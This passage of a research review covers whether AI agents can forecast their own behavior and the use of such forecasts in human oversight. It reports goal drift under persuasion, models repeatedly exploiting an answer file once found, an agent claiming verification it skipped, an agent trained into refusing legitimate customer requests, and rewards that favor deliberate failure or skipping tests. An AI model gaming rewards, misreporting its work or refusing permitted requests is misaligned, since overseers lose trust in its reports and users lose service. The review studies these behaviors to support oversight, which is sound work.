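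Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured a similar decline in nine mostly older models. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Shortening the history made the models decline faster, whereas removing old turns had helped the non-reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Mittal attributes the faster decline to the loss of reasoning the models still needed. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what is removed. A summary may make an agent more reliable if it drops old mistakes, but less reliable if it drops the agent's working notes. An agent asked for a forecast at step 5 doesn't know what a later summary will leave out.

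Added text can also break a behavior that had seemed reliable. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, had to process a ledger of 400 records and begin each answer with a counter that went up by one. The model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. When a block of irrelevant text came before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs. Giving the model a list of the codes it had already seen reduced its errors in spotting duplicates, but also broke the counter in all 20 runs.

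In another test, Serval raised the counter by ten in a single past answer, and all 20 runs continued from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct value came before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. In the test with irrelevant text, no run with the reminder made a counter error over 200 steps, compared with 15 of 20 without it. A single reminder was less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one after their first error, eight recovered for at least five steps, and four of those eight later went wrong again.

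These results come from one small model and an artificial task, but they suggest another reason to ask forecasting questions in a forked run. Even a harmless question adds text to the history, and Serval's model was sensitive to text unrelated to the counter.

The ledger also shows how a change in the situation can look like drift. The model made 0.0019 duplicate-recognition errors per step before step 200 and 0.011 afterwards. Yet it was no worse at recognizing codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. The additional errors involved codes from 150 or 300 steps back, which can't occur early in a run, and new codes that it wrongly reported as duplicates. The task was harder late in the run, so the higher error rate does not by itself show that the model had started handling the same case differently.

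### Goals under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied how agents drift from a goal. They told an agent managing a simulated stock portfolio to pursue either profit or lower carbon emissions. News articles and emails from clients argued for the other goal but never ordered the agent to change. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its goal without this pressure, minus the share it put into them with the pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

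Under pressure and with a simple statement of the goal, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to pursue profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to reduce emissions. A more emphatic instruction to ignore everything but the goal greatly reduced the drift.

The researchers then required the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, and in 240 runs it never bought stocks that conflicted with its final goal. Its only drift was sometimes failing to sell a few conflicting stocks it already held. The other models also failed to sell such stocks more often than they bought new ones. A forecast that covers only the actions an agent will take would miss these failures to act.

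Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for drift, including the distance between the instructions and the later decisions. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, almost all of the drift scores were much lower, so distance alone probably does not explain the drift. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own turns with random strings. The more of these turns the history contained, the more the agents drifted, which suggests that agents continue the pattern of their past behavior. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The random strings might also have disrupted the agents in other ways.

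Some models may resist drift better because they remind themselves of their goal and reason about it along the way. In a test of this explanation, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over a profit-seeking phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude drifted more when it took over one written by GPT-4o mini. These results only partly support the explanation, because the differences were usually not statistically significant and Claude still drifted much less than GPT-4o mini in both cases.

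Drift can happen quickly in more realistic work. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in random order. The agents had a standing instruction to save time by relying on a stored login instead of checking the user's authorization again, but comments in the code contained arguments for the extra check. GPT-5 mini broke the instruction more often as the run went on, reaching a 100% violation rate by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it.

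Because the order was random, the later requests were no harder than the earlier ones. But by the ninth request the agent had read many more of the comments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer run from the effect of more persuasion. Many people would welcome GPT-5 mini's drift toward security, but it would still mislead anyone who checked the agent's first few answers and expected the rest to follow the same rule.

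### Taking over another agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the newer models kept to their profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, despite pressure to abandon it for lower emissions. Only GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison, drifted.

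The newer models then took over a run for ten steps after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps.

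Some models also kept acting as they had earlier in the run, even after their instructions changed. The researchers had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then told it to lower emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch to the new goal, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it used reasoning.

It is uncertain how far these effects extend to other tasks. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to order a queue of patients, most of the newer models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task made the right action clearer. The setting also mattered for GPT-5 mini, which was among the models most resistant to drift in the trading simulation but drifted completely in Saebo and colleagues' coding task.

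A model can therefore forecast correctly that it will keep its goal when it starts a task from scratch, but be wrong about the same decision when it takes over someone else's work. Such handoffs are common when several agents share a task. *History Anchors* (2026) examines the same question for safety, testing whether a model that takes over after an unsafe action, perhaps by a weaker model or an attacker, returns to a safe course or continues the unsafe one.

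### After the first exploit

Behavior can also change suddenly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, with all earlier games kept in the history. The models could also browse a set of files, one of which contained the answer. Reading that file counted as exploiting a flaw.

Three models, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played 20 such series each. They often needed several games to find and use the file, but after that they almost always used it again. Two other models never found and used it in this setting.

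The behavior that Roth and colleagues call addictive has a simpler explanation. Once a model has read the file, it can see from its history where the file is and that the method works. Series in which the file is easy to find will also contain more exploits throughout. A researcher could test whether the first exploit itself changes a model's behavior by telling some models at the start where the file is, without having them open it.

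Either way, an event like this defeats a forecast made at the start. In an invented example, an agent has a 5% chance of using the file in any game before it has done so for the first time, and a 95% chance in every game afterwards. The chance that it uses the file in the tenth game is

$$(1-0.95^9)\times 0.95 + 0.95^9\times 0.05 \approx 0.38$$

An agent that predicted the tenth game from its behavior in the first would forecast 5%, which is far too low. The correct forecast is 38%, but even that doesn't fit any actual run well, because by the tenth game the chance is 95% if the agent has already used the file and 5% if it hasn't. That forecast's expected Brier score is 0.24, almost as bad as the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. A new forecast after the ninth game can score 0.05 if the forecaster can see whether the agent has used the file.

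The agent also has to foresee the circumstances that would make it more likely to use an exploit. In separate tests by Roth and colleagues, most models exploited flaws more often as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding these exploits in the instructions reduced them in all five models tested but didn't eliminate them. The forecast "I will not look for the answer" may therefore be accurate for an easy game but poor for one the agent keeps losing.

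### Measuring the causes separately

A brief search found no study that asked agents to forecast their own drift. The closest result comes from Arike and colleagues, who asked each agent at the end of a simulation which goal it was following. Models that had drifted more were more likely to state the wrong goal. GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs with both pressure and a change of goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. However, the agents were describing a run that had already happened, not forecasting one. The link between drift and stating the wrong goal also may not hold for newer models, since some that Menon and colleagues tested identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it.

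An experiment could measure the three causes by repeating both the runs and the forecasts from several steps in a task. The task's files and tools must be copyable at any step. At steps 0, 20, 40 and 60, the researcher copies the run and asks each copy the same question, such as how likely the agent is to edit the configuration if a test fails just after step 60. The researcher also asks how likely the edit is overall, without assuming that the test fails.

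To measure the variation between samples and find the noise ceiling at step 60, the researcher has 30 copies of the agent choose their next action from the same history.

To measure the effect of unknown observations, the researcher starts more copies at step 20 and runs them to step 60. The tools work normally for half of the copies, while for the other half, results that could vary, such as whether the test fails, follow a fixed script. The reduction in $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ with the script shows how much of the uncertainty came from the environment. The remaining variance comes mostly from the agent's own earlier choices.

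Measuring drift requires putting the agent in the same situation at different points in a run. The researcher makes the same test fail after 5, 20 and 60 steps, in separate copies of the run with the same files, and compares how often the agent edits the configuration. This avoids the problem with the duplicate codes, where later cases were harder. If the rate changes, further copies can show why. The researcher can replace the steps before the failure with neutral text of the same length, as Arike and colleagues did, or vary the number of mistakes in the history, as Sinha and colleagues did.

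The forecasts then show what the agent knew about these changes. If its forecast at step 0 matches its behavior at step 5 but not at step 60, it failed to foresee its drift. If its forecast is still wrong when asked again at step 60, it also failed to notice the drift afterward. When behavior changes suddenly, the researcher should analyze copies of the agent from before and after the first exploit separately, because averaging them would hide the change.

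## Can training make self-forecasts better?

Training can bring an agent's forecasts of success much closer to its real success rate, mainly because the agent learns how often it fails and which tasks are too hard for it. So far, it has done little to help agents tell whether a particular attempt will succeed. Models can also learn to answer narrow questions about their own behavior, but what they learn seldom carries over to other questions, and the training can change the behavior they were asked about.

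### Turning a score into a reward

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of a model's outputs a reward and the training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. For a forecast, the reward should be highest on average when the model states the true probability. One minus the squared error has this property:

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

Here $c$ is the forecast, and $Y$ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The reward is one minus the Brier score. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is $1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$, which is highest when $c = p$. An agent with a 30% chance of success gets 0.79 on average for forecasting 30%, and 0.70 for forecasting either 0% or 60%.

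A reward based on the absolute difference, $1-|c-Y|$, teaches the wrong forecast. The same agent would average 0.58 for forecasting 30% and 0.70 for forecasting 0%, so it would learn to say 0% whenever failure was more likely than success. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that some recently proposed rewards, including one based on an absolute difference, are not proper scoring rules.

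Researchers usually want a model to succeed as well as forecast accurately, so they reward both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. If the model's stated confidence matches its true probability of being correct, $p$, its expected score is $p^2$, which rises as the model is right more often.

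The logarithmic score also favors honest forecasts, but it has no lower limit, and adding it to a reward for success can encourage deliberate failure. If a model has a 50% chance of being right and reports that chance honestly, its expected reward is $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would get 0. Deliberate failure has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

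Other parts of the training can also change which forecast scores best. Many methods penalize a model for moving far from its original state. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) omits that penalty because it would make the model balance accuracy against staying close to the original.

### Learning from repeated attempts

Hathidara applied the Brier reward to every step of a long task. In each of 120 rounds, an agent built on the 7B Qwen model attempted four ALFWorld tasks six times each. At every step it wrote an action, followed by the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. Each step was then labeled with the outcome of the attempt. This kind of training already uses repeated attempts, so the labels required no extra ones.

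Each step becomes more or less likely according to its advantage, which compares it with the other attempts at the same task:

$$A = (Y - \bar{Y}) + (r - \bar{r})$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the share of the six attempts that succeeded, and $\bar{r}$ is the group's average forecast reward. Suppose two of the six attempts succeed. A forecast of 80% earns 0.96 in each successful attempt and 0.36 in each failed one, for an average of 0.56, while a forecast of 33% averages 0.78. Over many rounds, the higher reward for lower forecasts pushes the forecasts for that task down toward the agent's success rate.

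Before training a live agent, Hathidara tried the method on recorded runs of the untrained agent in ALFWorld, in the text game TextWorld, and in WebShop, a simulated online store. Given the beginning of a recorded run, the model received more reward for repeating the next recorded action and for making a forecast close to the run's outcome. The forecasts' AUROC over all steps rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld, and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop.

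However, a formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After Hathidara removed what this formula could explain, the trained forecasts still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with about 0.5 for the untrained ones. Training had therefore added some information beyond step number and output length. The WebShop figure is the least certain, because only about 20 of the steps came from successful runs.

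In WebShop, the choice of reward formula made little difference to AUROC. Six formulas, including one based on the absolute difference, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, while training with no reward for forecasts gave 0.56. But AUROC measures only ranking, so this comparison would not show how an absolute difference pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

Training also made another warning signal worse: the sharpness of the model's token probabilities. Before training, this sharpness predicted success better than the model's stated confidence in all three environments. Afterwards, stated confidence was the better predictor. In TextWorld and WebShop, the token probabilities were sharpest on steps from failed runs, so a monitor that relied on them would have been misleading.

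The table shows the results for the live agent in ALFWorld. Hathidara trained four versions of the agent with slightly different forecast rewards, and a control rewarded only for writing its forecast in the right format.

| Measure | Untrained | Format only | Four forecast-trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
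| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.137–0.157 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Success among the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

Calibration error changed the most, falling from 0.42 to below 0.12, but an agent could achieve most of that drop by learning only the overall success rate. In the first three steps, always forecasting that rate would give a Brier score of about 0.16, and the trained agents did only slightly better. The improvement in AUROC is better evidence that the forecasts became more informative, because a constant forecast can't raise it.

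None of the four versions used the Brier reward alone. One added $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$ to keep forecasts away from 0% and 100%. With this term, if the true chance of success is $p$, the forecast that earns the most reward is $(p+0.2)/1.4$ instead of $p$. In the untrained agent's data, 5.7% of steps came from successful attempts, and at that rate the highest-reward forecast would be about 18%. That version's forecasts averaged 16%, so much of its remaining calibration error may come from the added term. Two versions that instead rewarded forecasts for differing from the group's average ended at about 8%. Each version was trained only once, so small differences between them may be chance.

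### Recognizing hard tasks sooner

Before training, the agent could already rank tasks fairly well once it had seen the result of an action, but not at the first step. In a check where it always chose its most likely output, its first forecast was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks. After training, its first forecast distinguished some tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail.

However, when Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, the first forecast was still no better than chance. Over the first three steps, the within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and no version met the criterion for improvement Hathidara had set in advance. Only 7 to 13 tasks had a mix of successes and failures both before and after training, so the test could have missed a modest gain.

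The training also did not help a manager choose which tasks to keep once the agent had taken a few steps. If the manager had kept only the half of the tasks with the highest average forecasts over the first three steps, the success rate would have been 36% before training and 35% to 36% after. The training does help a manager who has to choose earlier.

The training method helps explain why the agent learned to tell tasks apart but not attempts at the same task. If all six attempts at a task fail, training pushes every forecast from those attempts toward zero, including those made at the first step. The agent can learn what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one only from tasks with both successes and failures, and these were a minority in the test set.

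In TextWorld, the trained agent got better at telling attempts at the same task apart early on. Its within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but did not rise over the whole run. A comparison with the format-only control could not show whether the forecast reward caused the gain. In ALFWorld, a larger agent with 14 billion parameters improved from 0.70 to 0.73 when attempts at different tasks were compared together, a change within the margin of error.

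### Training on questions about edited prompts

Zeng and colleagues trained models to answer their nine types of question, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. They took prompts from about 100 public datasets and kept their test collections out of training. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed some edits that looked harmless but might change the answer, and others that looked important but might not change it. The model being trained then answered the original and edited prompts several times, and the labels came from its answers.

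A response in the right format earned 0.5 points, plus up to 1 more for accuracy. For questions about rates, the accuracy reward was one minus the squared difference between the model's estimate and the rate measured in its samples.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill before training | −0.01 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Average skill after training | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.13 |
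| Without the two free-text questions, before | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Without the two free-text questions, after | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of the raw gain due to better answers, not valid format | 45% | 88% | 38% |
| Change on a general exam, in percentage points | +2.6 | −4.6 | −5.1 |

All three models improved on average, but the middle rows show that on the seven questions that don't require free text, training only brought them up to the level of the dummy predictor on average. They may have learned mainly how often their answers change, much as Hathidara's agent learned how often it fails. However, all three models beat the dummy predictor on one of the seven, choosing which of three edits is most likely to change the answer, with skills between 0.07 and 0.11.

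Much of the gain for Llama and GPT-OSS came from giving usable answers more often. Early in training, GPT-OSS often reached its token limit while reasoning and gave no answer.

Training on one type of question affected the others unevenly. GPT-OSS reached an average skill of 0.14 when it trained only on predicting whether it would answer correctly, slightly higher than when it trained on everything. Qwen's average skill fell from 0.11 to 0.07 when it trained only on recalling its own confidence, and it got worse at predicting its full output when trained to do so. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, did more harm. When Llama was trained this way on one question type, it produced gibberish on others, and its average skill fell below its level before training.

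Zeng and colleagues also made training data by forking conversations of up to ten turns and changing one element in each fork. The data covered 20 behaviors, including flattery and self-preservation, with simulated tools for eight of them. In one fork, an assistant planning staff meals received new instructions to give animal welfare high priority. A judge model then scored how strongly the final conversation showed the behavior, and the model in training had to predict that score without seeing either version of the conversation.

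This is closer to forecasting a long run, because the effect of a change has to carry through several later turns. Training on these forks alone improved Llama and GPT-OSS on the single-prompt benchmark but made Qwen worse. That benchmark doesn't test whether the models became better at forecasting conversations. Some behaviors nearly always received a score of 1 or 2, so a model could earn much of the reward by learning the typical score for each behavior.

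### Training an agent to list its next actions

Yu and colleagues call their method of training agents on forecasts of their own actions CoPE. It adds a forecasting instruction to the histories of successful runs and combines two aims in the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+K} \mid h_t)\;\Big|\; Y=1\Big]$$

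$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual loss for learning to complete tasks, $p$ is the probability the model gives to the list of actions when it forecasts, and $\lambda$ is a weight that Yu and colleagues set to 0.01. $K$ is the number of actions to forecast beyond the current one. They use the forecasts only for training. Afterward, the agent acts one step at a time and never receives the forecasting instruction.

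| Tasks | Success without action forecasts | Success with CoPE |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 90.5% | 95.5% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 64.5% | 77.0% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 64.5% | 72.5% |
| AppWorld (consumer apps), normal | 41.7% | 55.4% |
| AppWorld, challenge | 18.7% | 22.5% |
| Customer service, telecom | 38.8% | 40.6% |
| Customer service, retail | 17.5% | 29.4% |
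| Customer service, airline | 26.2% | 16.2% |

On ScienceWorld, forecasting only the current action raised the success rate by 2 points. Forecasting the next two actions as well raised it by 8 points, and forecasting four actions ahead helped slightly less. A successful run can contain mistakes from which the agent later recovers. A model that forecasts only the current action learns to reproduce those mistakes, while one that forecasts further ahead also learns the recoveries.

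These gains show that learning to forecast can improve how an agent acts, but the forecasts would be biased. CoPE learns only what the agent does when it succeeds, so it underestimates the probability of actions that usually end in failure, such as the configuration edit in the earlier example, and these are the actions a supervisor would most want to know about.

The airline result shows how strongly this selection can skew the runs that CoPE learns from. In 38% of the airline tasks, the right response leaves the database unchanged, so the agent can succeed by refusing the customer's request. Early in training, the agent succeeded at 52% of these tasks and at 8.9% of those that required a change. If it attempted all the tasks equally often, about 78% of its successful runs came from tasks where refusing was enough. CoPE learned from the successful runs and carried the refusals over to requests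 that the agent should have granted.

Including the failed runs would correct the bias, but when Yu and colleagues did so, the agent learned to imitate its failures and its success fell to zero within a few training steps. Hathidara's forecasts avoid this problem because a low probability of success contains no failed action for the agent to copy. One possible solution is to train a separate forecasting model on all the runs, without changing the acting model. Yu and colleagues trained a separate forecaster and found that it could help an ordinary agent choose better actions, but they did not test whether its probabilities were accurate.

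### A target that moves

CoPE is designed to change the agent's behavior. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model only to describe itself can also change its behavior, so its description may be out of date as soon as training ends.

Researchers asked four models yes-or-no questions on 151 topics. A model claimed a certain trait by answering "yes" to some questions and "no" to others. The quantity to predict was the gap between how often a model claimed the trait when that required a "yes" and when it required a "no". The researchers chose this gap because it varies from model to model, whereas overall rates of agreement are similar. In training, the model saw a group of questions and learned to state how many times out of 100 it would answer "yes" to questions like them.

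The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with its behavior on 40 topics left out of the training.

| Model | Before training | After, with its new behavior | After, with its old behavior | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

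Training improved all four models' predictions of their own behavior, but it also changed that behavior. After training, Qwen's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behavior and 0.85 with its new behavior, so checking them only against the old behavior would have overstated their accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama, whose behavior changed most, was partly describing its behavior from before training. The table supports that interpretation for Qwen but not clearly for Llama, whose predictions fit its new behavior better than its old. Training may have moved Llama's behavior toward the numbers it had learned to give, but no experiment tested that.

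On the demographic bias test, one of the nine original evaluations, self-reports improved for all four models. For three of them, other models' average behavior also became a better predictor of what the trained model did, so part of the gain came from the trained models behaving more like other models. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to predict features of single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done, its improvement on this test came entirely from behaving more like other models.

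The improvement was also narrow. Training on single answers raised the models' accuracy at predicting such answers from 34–62% to 65–74%, depending on the model, but hardly improved their predictions of their own habits.

One remedy is to measure the behavior again after training and repeat the training with the new measurements. In a hypothetical example, a model edits the configuration in 15% of runs, and training it to predict 15% lowers the rate to 11%. Training the original model to predict 11% lowers the rate further, to 9.4%, and more rounds bring the predicted and actual rates together at about 8.3%. This works only if each round changes the behavior less than the one before. Blandfort and Pawar carried out one round.

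Zeng and colleagues tested a different form of this remedy. At regular intervals, they had the current version of Llama-3.1-8B answer some of the training prompts again and used the new answers to replace the old labels. They report no significant difference from keeping the original labels, but this conclusion is based on supervised training, where the AUROC was 0.73 with the original labels and 0.72 to 0.73 with refreshed ones. In reinforcement learning, all six refresh schedules produced lower AUROCs (0.51 to 0.67) than the original labels (0.70).

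The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Blandfort and Pawar measured whether behavior changed, while Zeng and colleagues measured whether new labels improved the predictions. A model's behavior can change while the old labels remain useful, especially if the new labels come from few samples and are noisy. The new labels would also be at a disadvantage if the test labels still described the original model.

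The kind of training probably matters as well. Blandfort and Pawar's models learned to state how often they say yes to certain questions, which is very close to the behavior being measured. Zeng and colleagues' models learned whether an edit would change an arithmetic answer, which has less to do with how a model does arithmetic. But that training also lowered Qwen's and GPT-OSS's exam scores by about 5 points, so it affected more than their self-descriptions. Researchers could settle the matter by measuring behavior before and after training in both setups, with enough samples to tell a real change from noise, and scoring the same predictions against both sets of measurements.

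### Rewarding an agent for being predictable

An agent that always does the same thing is easier to forecast, so rewarding accurate self-forecasts can also reward predictable behavior. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ and honestly forecasts $p$, its expected Brier reward is $1 - p(1-p)$. An agent that tries hard and succeeds half the time gets 0.75 on average, while one that fails on purpose and forecasts failure gets 1.

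RLCR and Hathidara's method also reward success, which removes the reason to fail on purpose. But the agent still has a reason to prefer easy tasks. If success earns 1 point and the forecast earns the Brier reward, an agent that forecasts its true chance of success, $p$, has an expected total of $1 + p^2$. Switching from tasks with a 50% chance of success to tasks with a 90% chance then adds 0.56 points, compared with 0.40 if only success were rewarded.

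Rewards for forecasting actions could do more harm. Suppose the invoice agent can work in two ways. If it runs the tests and reacts to the results, it succeeds 60% of the time and correctly predicts its next action 70% of the time. If it makes one standard edit and stops, it succeeds 55% of the time and always predicts its next action. Let success earn 1 point and a correct prediction earn $w$ points. The second way earns more when

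$$0.55 + w > 0.60 + 0.70\,w$$

which is true for any $w$ above about 0.17. The agent would then learn to skip the tests, since their results are what make its next move uncertain.

This argument comes from the formulas, and none of the experiments above tested it directly. Hathidara's agents succeeded about as often after training as before in ALFWorld, and more often in TextWorld (26% of attempts, up from 15%), but their training included a reward for success and they couldn't choose their tasks. The airline agent did turn to an easy action, refusal, but it did so because CoPE trained it to copy its successful runs, not because it was rewarded for accurate forecasts. Blandfort and Pawar's models became more typical without any reward for being predictable. These results show that training on self-forecasts can change behavior in unwanted ways, but they don't show an agent making itself dull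 to improve its score.

The reward can also favor a dishonest forecast when the forecast stays in the agent's history and influences what the agent does next. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the forecaster will be honest if it treats the outcome as unaffected by its forecast. A developer could approximate this by asking for the forecast in a copy of the run and scoring it against what the agent does in the original.

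Forking would not stop the training itself from changing the agent, because the same weights produce the forecasts and the actions. In Hathidara's method, each step's reward applies to the action and the forecast together, so an action can become more likely just because an accurate forecast followed it. Applying the forecast reward only to the words of the forecast, or giving the forecaster separate weights, should weaken this effect. To check whether the effect matters, a researcher could train two agents that differ only in whether accurate forecasts earn a reward, let both choose their own tasks and tools, and compare how often each runs a test whose result it can't predict.

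## Could self-forecasts help people oversee agents?

Self-forecasts can help people choose which runs to review when a failure costs several times as much as a review, but not so much that every run needs one. A plan the agent states in advance can help people notice when it skips a check or goes beyond its task. Before a model is released, asking it how it would behave can suggest what to test, but its saying that it wouldn't do something is a poor reason to skip a test.

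### When should a person take over?

Suppose a company gives an agent 100 tasks, and 10 of the runs will fail. The company asks the agent in each run how likely it is to succeed, and has a person review the run if the forecast is low. If this flags 60% of the failures and 20% of the successes, the person reviews 6 failures and 18 successes. Only 6 of the 24 flagged runs are failures, and the other 4 failures go unreviewed.

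Reviewers therefore find a failure in one flagged run out of four, compared with one in ten if they picked runs at random. Let a review cost $r$ and an unreviewed failure cost $f$, and assume that a review always prevents the loss. Reviewing nothing costs $10f$, reviewing the flagged runs costs $24r + 4f$, and reviewing everything costs $100r$. The flags are worth using if

$$4r < f < 19r$$

The table shows the total cost if a review costs $20.

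| Cost of one failure | Review nothing | Review the 24 flagged runs | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $500 | $680 | $2,000 |
| $200 | $2,000 | $1,280 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | $4,480 | $2,000 |

When a failure costs $200, reviewing 24 runs at random would also cost $2,000 on average, so the whole saving of $720 comes from the forecasts. When a failure costs $1,000, reviewing every run is cheaper than using the flags, because the four missed failures cost more than reviewing the other 76 runs would. Real reviewers also miss failures, and if they catch only half, the flags are worth using when a failure costs between 8 and 38 times as much as a review.

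A yes-or-no flag with these rates has an AUROC of 0.70. The agents that reviewed finished patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study scored below 0.60, so their flags would be less useful than the example's. The web research agents described earlier would do better, but only at their last step.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a well-calibrated reviewing agent could accept patches automatically when it forecasts a high chance of success, and send the rest to people. With a cutoff of 70%, their ordinary reviewers would have accepted 72% of the failed patches, and the reviewers told to look for bugs would have accepted 45%. Another option is to use the lower of two forecasts, one made before the work and one after. This reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5. But most of the patches failed, so almost anything that lowered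 the forecasts would have helped.

The best cutoff depends on the costs. If a review costs $20 and a failure $200, a review pays for itself whenever the chance of failure is above 10%. An overconfident agent may forecast a 95% chance of success for runs that fail far more than 5% of the time, so the company first has to compare past forecasts with their outcomes. Hathidara also warns against relying only on an agent's highest forecasts. Among the 10% of early steps where the trained agents were most confident, higher confidence did not reliably mean more success.

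A warning also has to come before the damage. A forecast of likely failure can stop the company from releasing a finished patch, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. A company could ask for a forecast just before such actions instead of at every step.

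The same study suggests that many people already supervise by stepping in when needed. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. People who supervise this way need to know when to look, which they could learn from a forecast.

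An agent can also act on its uncertainty by stopping to ask the user, without expressing that uncertainty as a number. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Researchers could test this by copying the agent at each stop, letting the copies continue without an answer, and checking whether they fail more often than copies made at other steps.

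### Which departures from a plan matter?

A supervisor could flag any run in which the agent departs from its declared plan. In the tests by Oota and colleagues, this would have flagged between 32% and 88% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. Their matching rule ignores extra actions, so a supervisor who also flagged those would have more runs to review.

Reviewers pay less attention as they receive more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Most single actions are probably safe, so the low figure doesn't prove carelessness. But in a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about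 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most such requests with an automated check, but they also suggest that a reviewer who has just dismissed 50 harmless changes of plan is likely to dismiss the next one.

Frequent flags might also lead developers to make agents stick to their plans more strictly. Liu and colleagues found that agents followed the standard plan more closely on bugs they fixed than on bugs they didn't, but hard bugs could cause both the departures from the plan and the failures. Compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder set of bugs, where agents gave up early on writing tests to reproduce the bug and checked their patches with the project's existing tests. Strictness can also do harm, since following the plan sometimes led those agents to a wrong patch.

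Skipping a planned check deserves attention, especially if the agent later reports having done it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* describes an agent that planned to verify its data, went straight to its final answer, and then claimed to have verified it. A program can detect this by comparing the claim with the recorded tool calls. Under the paper's grading instructions, claiming to already know something the agent had planned to look up is also an early warning.

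An action outside the plan also deserves attention if it affects other people or is hard to undo, such as deleting records or messaging a customer. Reading an extra file or swapping two independent steps rarely needs attention.

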